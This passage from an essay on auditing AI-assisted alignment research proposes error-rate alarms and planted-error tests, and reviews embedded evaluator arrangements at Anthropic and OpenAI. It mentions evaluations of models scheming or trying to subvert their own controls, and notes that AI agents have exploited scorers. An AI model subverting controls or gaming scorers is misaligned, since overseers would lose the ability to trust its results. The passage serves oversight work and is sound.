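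Eighty audited works are far too few to compare AI-assisted with unaided research, which would take hundreds of pairs even with good judges. They can still show large changes from one year to the next. Suppose audits from the first few years give the normal levels below.

| Measure | Normal level | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Audited works with a serious error | 8 of 80 | 12 or more |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 42 of 60 | 37 or fewer |
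| Extra fall in score after two years for work that relied heavily on AI | None | 0.3 points or more on a five-point scale |

The alarms are deliberately sensitive. Each would go off by chance in about one year in ten, assuming that changes in a work's score have a standard deviation of one point. If the true share of works with serious errors rose from 10% to 20%, the alarm would go off about 90% of the time, but a rise to 15% would trigger it only about 55% of the time.

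At least one of the three measures would give a false alarm in about a quarter of years, so a single alarm should prompt a larger audit. Two false alarms in the same year would happen only about 3% of the time if the measures are independent. Developers should therefore treat two alarms in a year as a warning and stop relying on AI-led analyses in safety assessments until someone has rechecked them.

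With these records, the field could also count how many works depend on the same untested assumption. If a third of the year's safety evidence relied on one such assumption, testing it should take priority over producing more papers, even if every audit found no problems.

The programme has two obvious gaps. If a quarter of the works are conceptual, the audit would cover only about 20 of them, too few to estimate a separate error rate for conceptual work, so it would have to sample more of them. The programme also barely measures speed. The registered dates would show how long projects take, but the field would still need trials to estimate how long they would have taken without AI.

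### Who should measure

AI companies have the logs and the newest models, and they can randomise a roll-out. They also have a reason to prefer reassuring answers, and their methods aren't always good. METR (2026) found weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey. After getting access to private data, METR also questioned whether the company's models were still below an early warning threshold. An outside check is therefore useful even when a company publishes a long report.

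Several outside groups gained such access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

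METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows how such terms can work. Readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust because METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, and because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with four groups. One of them, Apollo Research, studies whether AI systems scheme. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because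 it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

The agreement closest to measuring alignment research itself is between OpenAI and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the results.

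The other two agreements have different aims. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers so that they can improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which may be very useful but is less of an independent check.

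In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees the company hasn't approved in advance.

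These limits would matter for a study of AI assistance. If an engineer casually mentions that an agent's faulty analysis nearly went into a safety report, assessors who can't talk to that engineer or read the messages might never hear of it. If they do, Apollo's terms would prevent them from publishing it without confirmation or other evidence.

None of the agreements specifically addresses whether AI makes alignment research better or worse, but embedded assessors could run the illustrative programme's audit inside a company. They would need to draw the sample themselves, because the company could otherwise choose its best work. They would also need permission in advance to publish the totals. A sentence such as "6 of 40 internal safety analyses contained a serious error" reveals no training method, so the company would have little legitimate reason to redact it.

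Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. A company could claim, for example, that its reviewers catch at least 80% of serious planted errors in AI-written analyses. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

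It is also risky to rely on auditors before anyone knows how to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. The same applies to research quality. If an assessor privately concludes that a company's AI-written research is sound, other researchers can't check the audit for flaws or improve the method.

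Funders are better placed to cover universities and nonprofits. They can require registration and a short record as conditions of a grant, but they can't see what happens inside AI companies. Researchers may also hide mistakes from whoever decides their next grant, so funders should pay a separate body to run the audits and report only totals back to them.

The work is probably best divided among three groups. Companies would randomise access to new models, embedded assessors would audit internal work, and funders would pay for audits of everything else. All three should use the same definition of a serious error so that their results are comparable.

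Assessors would also need to return regularly, since a six-week visit is too short to produce a two-year score. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a useful precedent because it assessed companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically whether or not anyone had released a new model.

### Fast models, private logs and gamed metrics

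One objection is that models change faster than studies finish. If a new model comes out every four months, a score assigned after two years applies to work done with a model six releases old. A precise estimate of that model's uplift would be mostly of historical interest.

Repeated measurement partly addresses this. A yearly audit covers whatever models people used that year, and a timed-access trial can report within weeks. Later scores also help to check earlier ones. If reviewers' first verdicts on work from 2026 predict the verdicts two years later, there is some reason to trust first verdicts on newer work. That inference fails if newer models make different kinds of mistakes.

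An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point shifts so gradually that people miss a large overall change. Comparing each year only with the one before would create this problem. The programme should therefore keep some tasks fixed and rerun them with the same open-weight model, which no developer can withdraw.

Logging seems manageable, since it takes two hours per work and software can do most of it. Privacy is a harder problem, because full logs can contain unpublished ideas, security details and half-formed thoughts that a researcher typed to a chatbot. Organisations should keep these logs themselves, let auditors read them only on site and only for the fifth of works drawn in the lottery, and delete them after the two-year score.

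Researchers who know that someone may read their AI conversations could move the sensitive ones to a private account. The logs would then be least accurate where researchers relied on AI in ways they didn't want to admit. Allowing an entry such as "used AI here, not logged" would help, because a visible gap is less misleading than a log that falsely looks complete. Nobody should use the logs to judge individual researchers.

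The hardest objection to answer is that people will game any published metric. If a low error rate wins grants, authors can lower theirs by making vaguer claims, which are harder to prove wrong. If the field publishes its planted errors, developers may train models on them, and reviewers who use those models will appear to improve. AI agents have already found ways to exploit scorers that researchers had tried hard to protect.

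Secrecy and random selection make gaming harder. Auditors can plant new errors every year, keep them out of public data, and announce the chosen works only after the authors have submitted them. They should record how specific each work's claims are as well as its errors, so that the results show whether claims are getting vaguer. Publishing only totals for the whole field gives individual authors less to gain from gaming, though a company would still care about its own figure. The two-year score is the hardest to manipulate, because authors don't know, even with a model's help, what later evidence will show.
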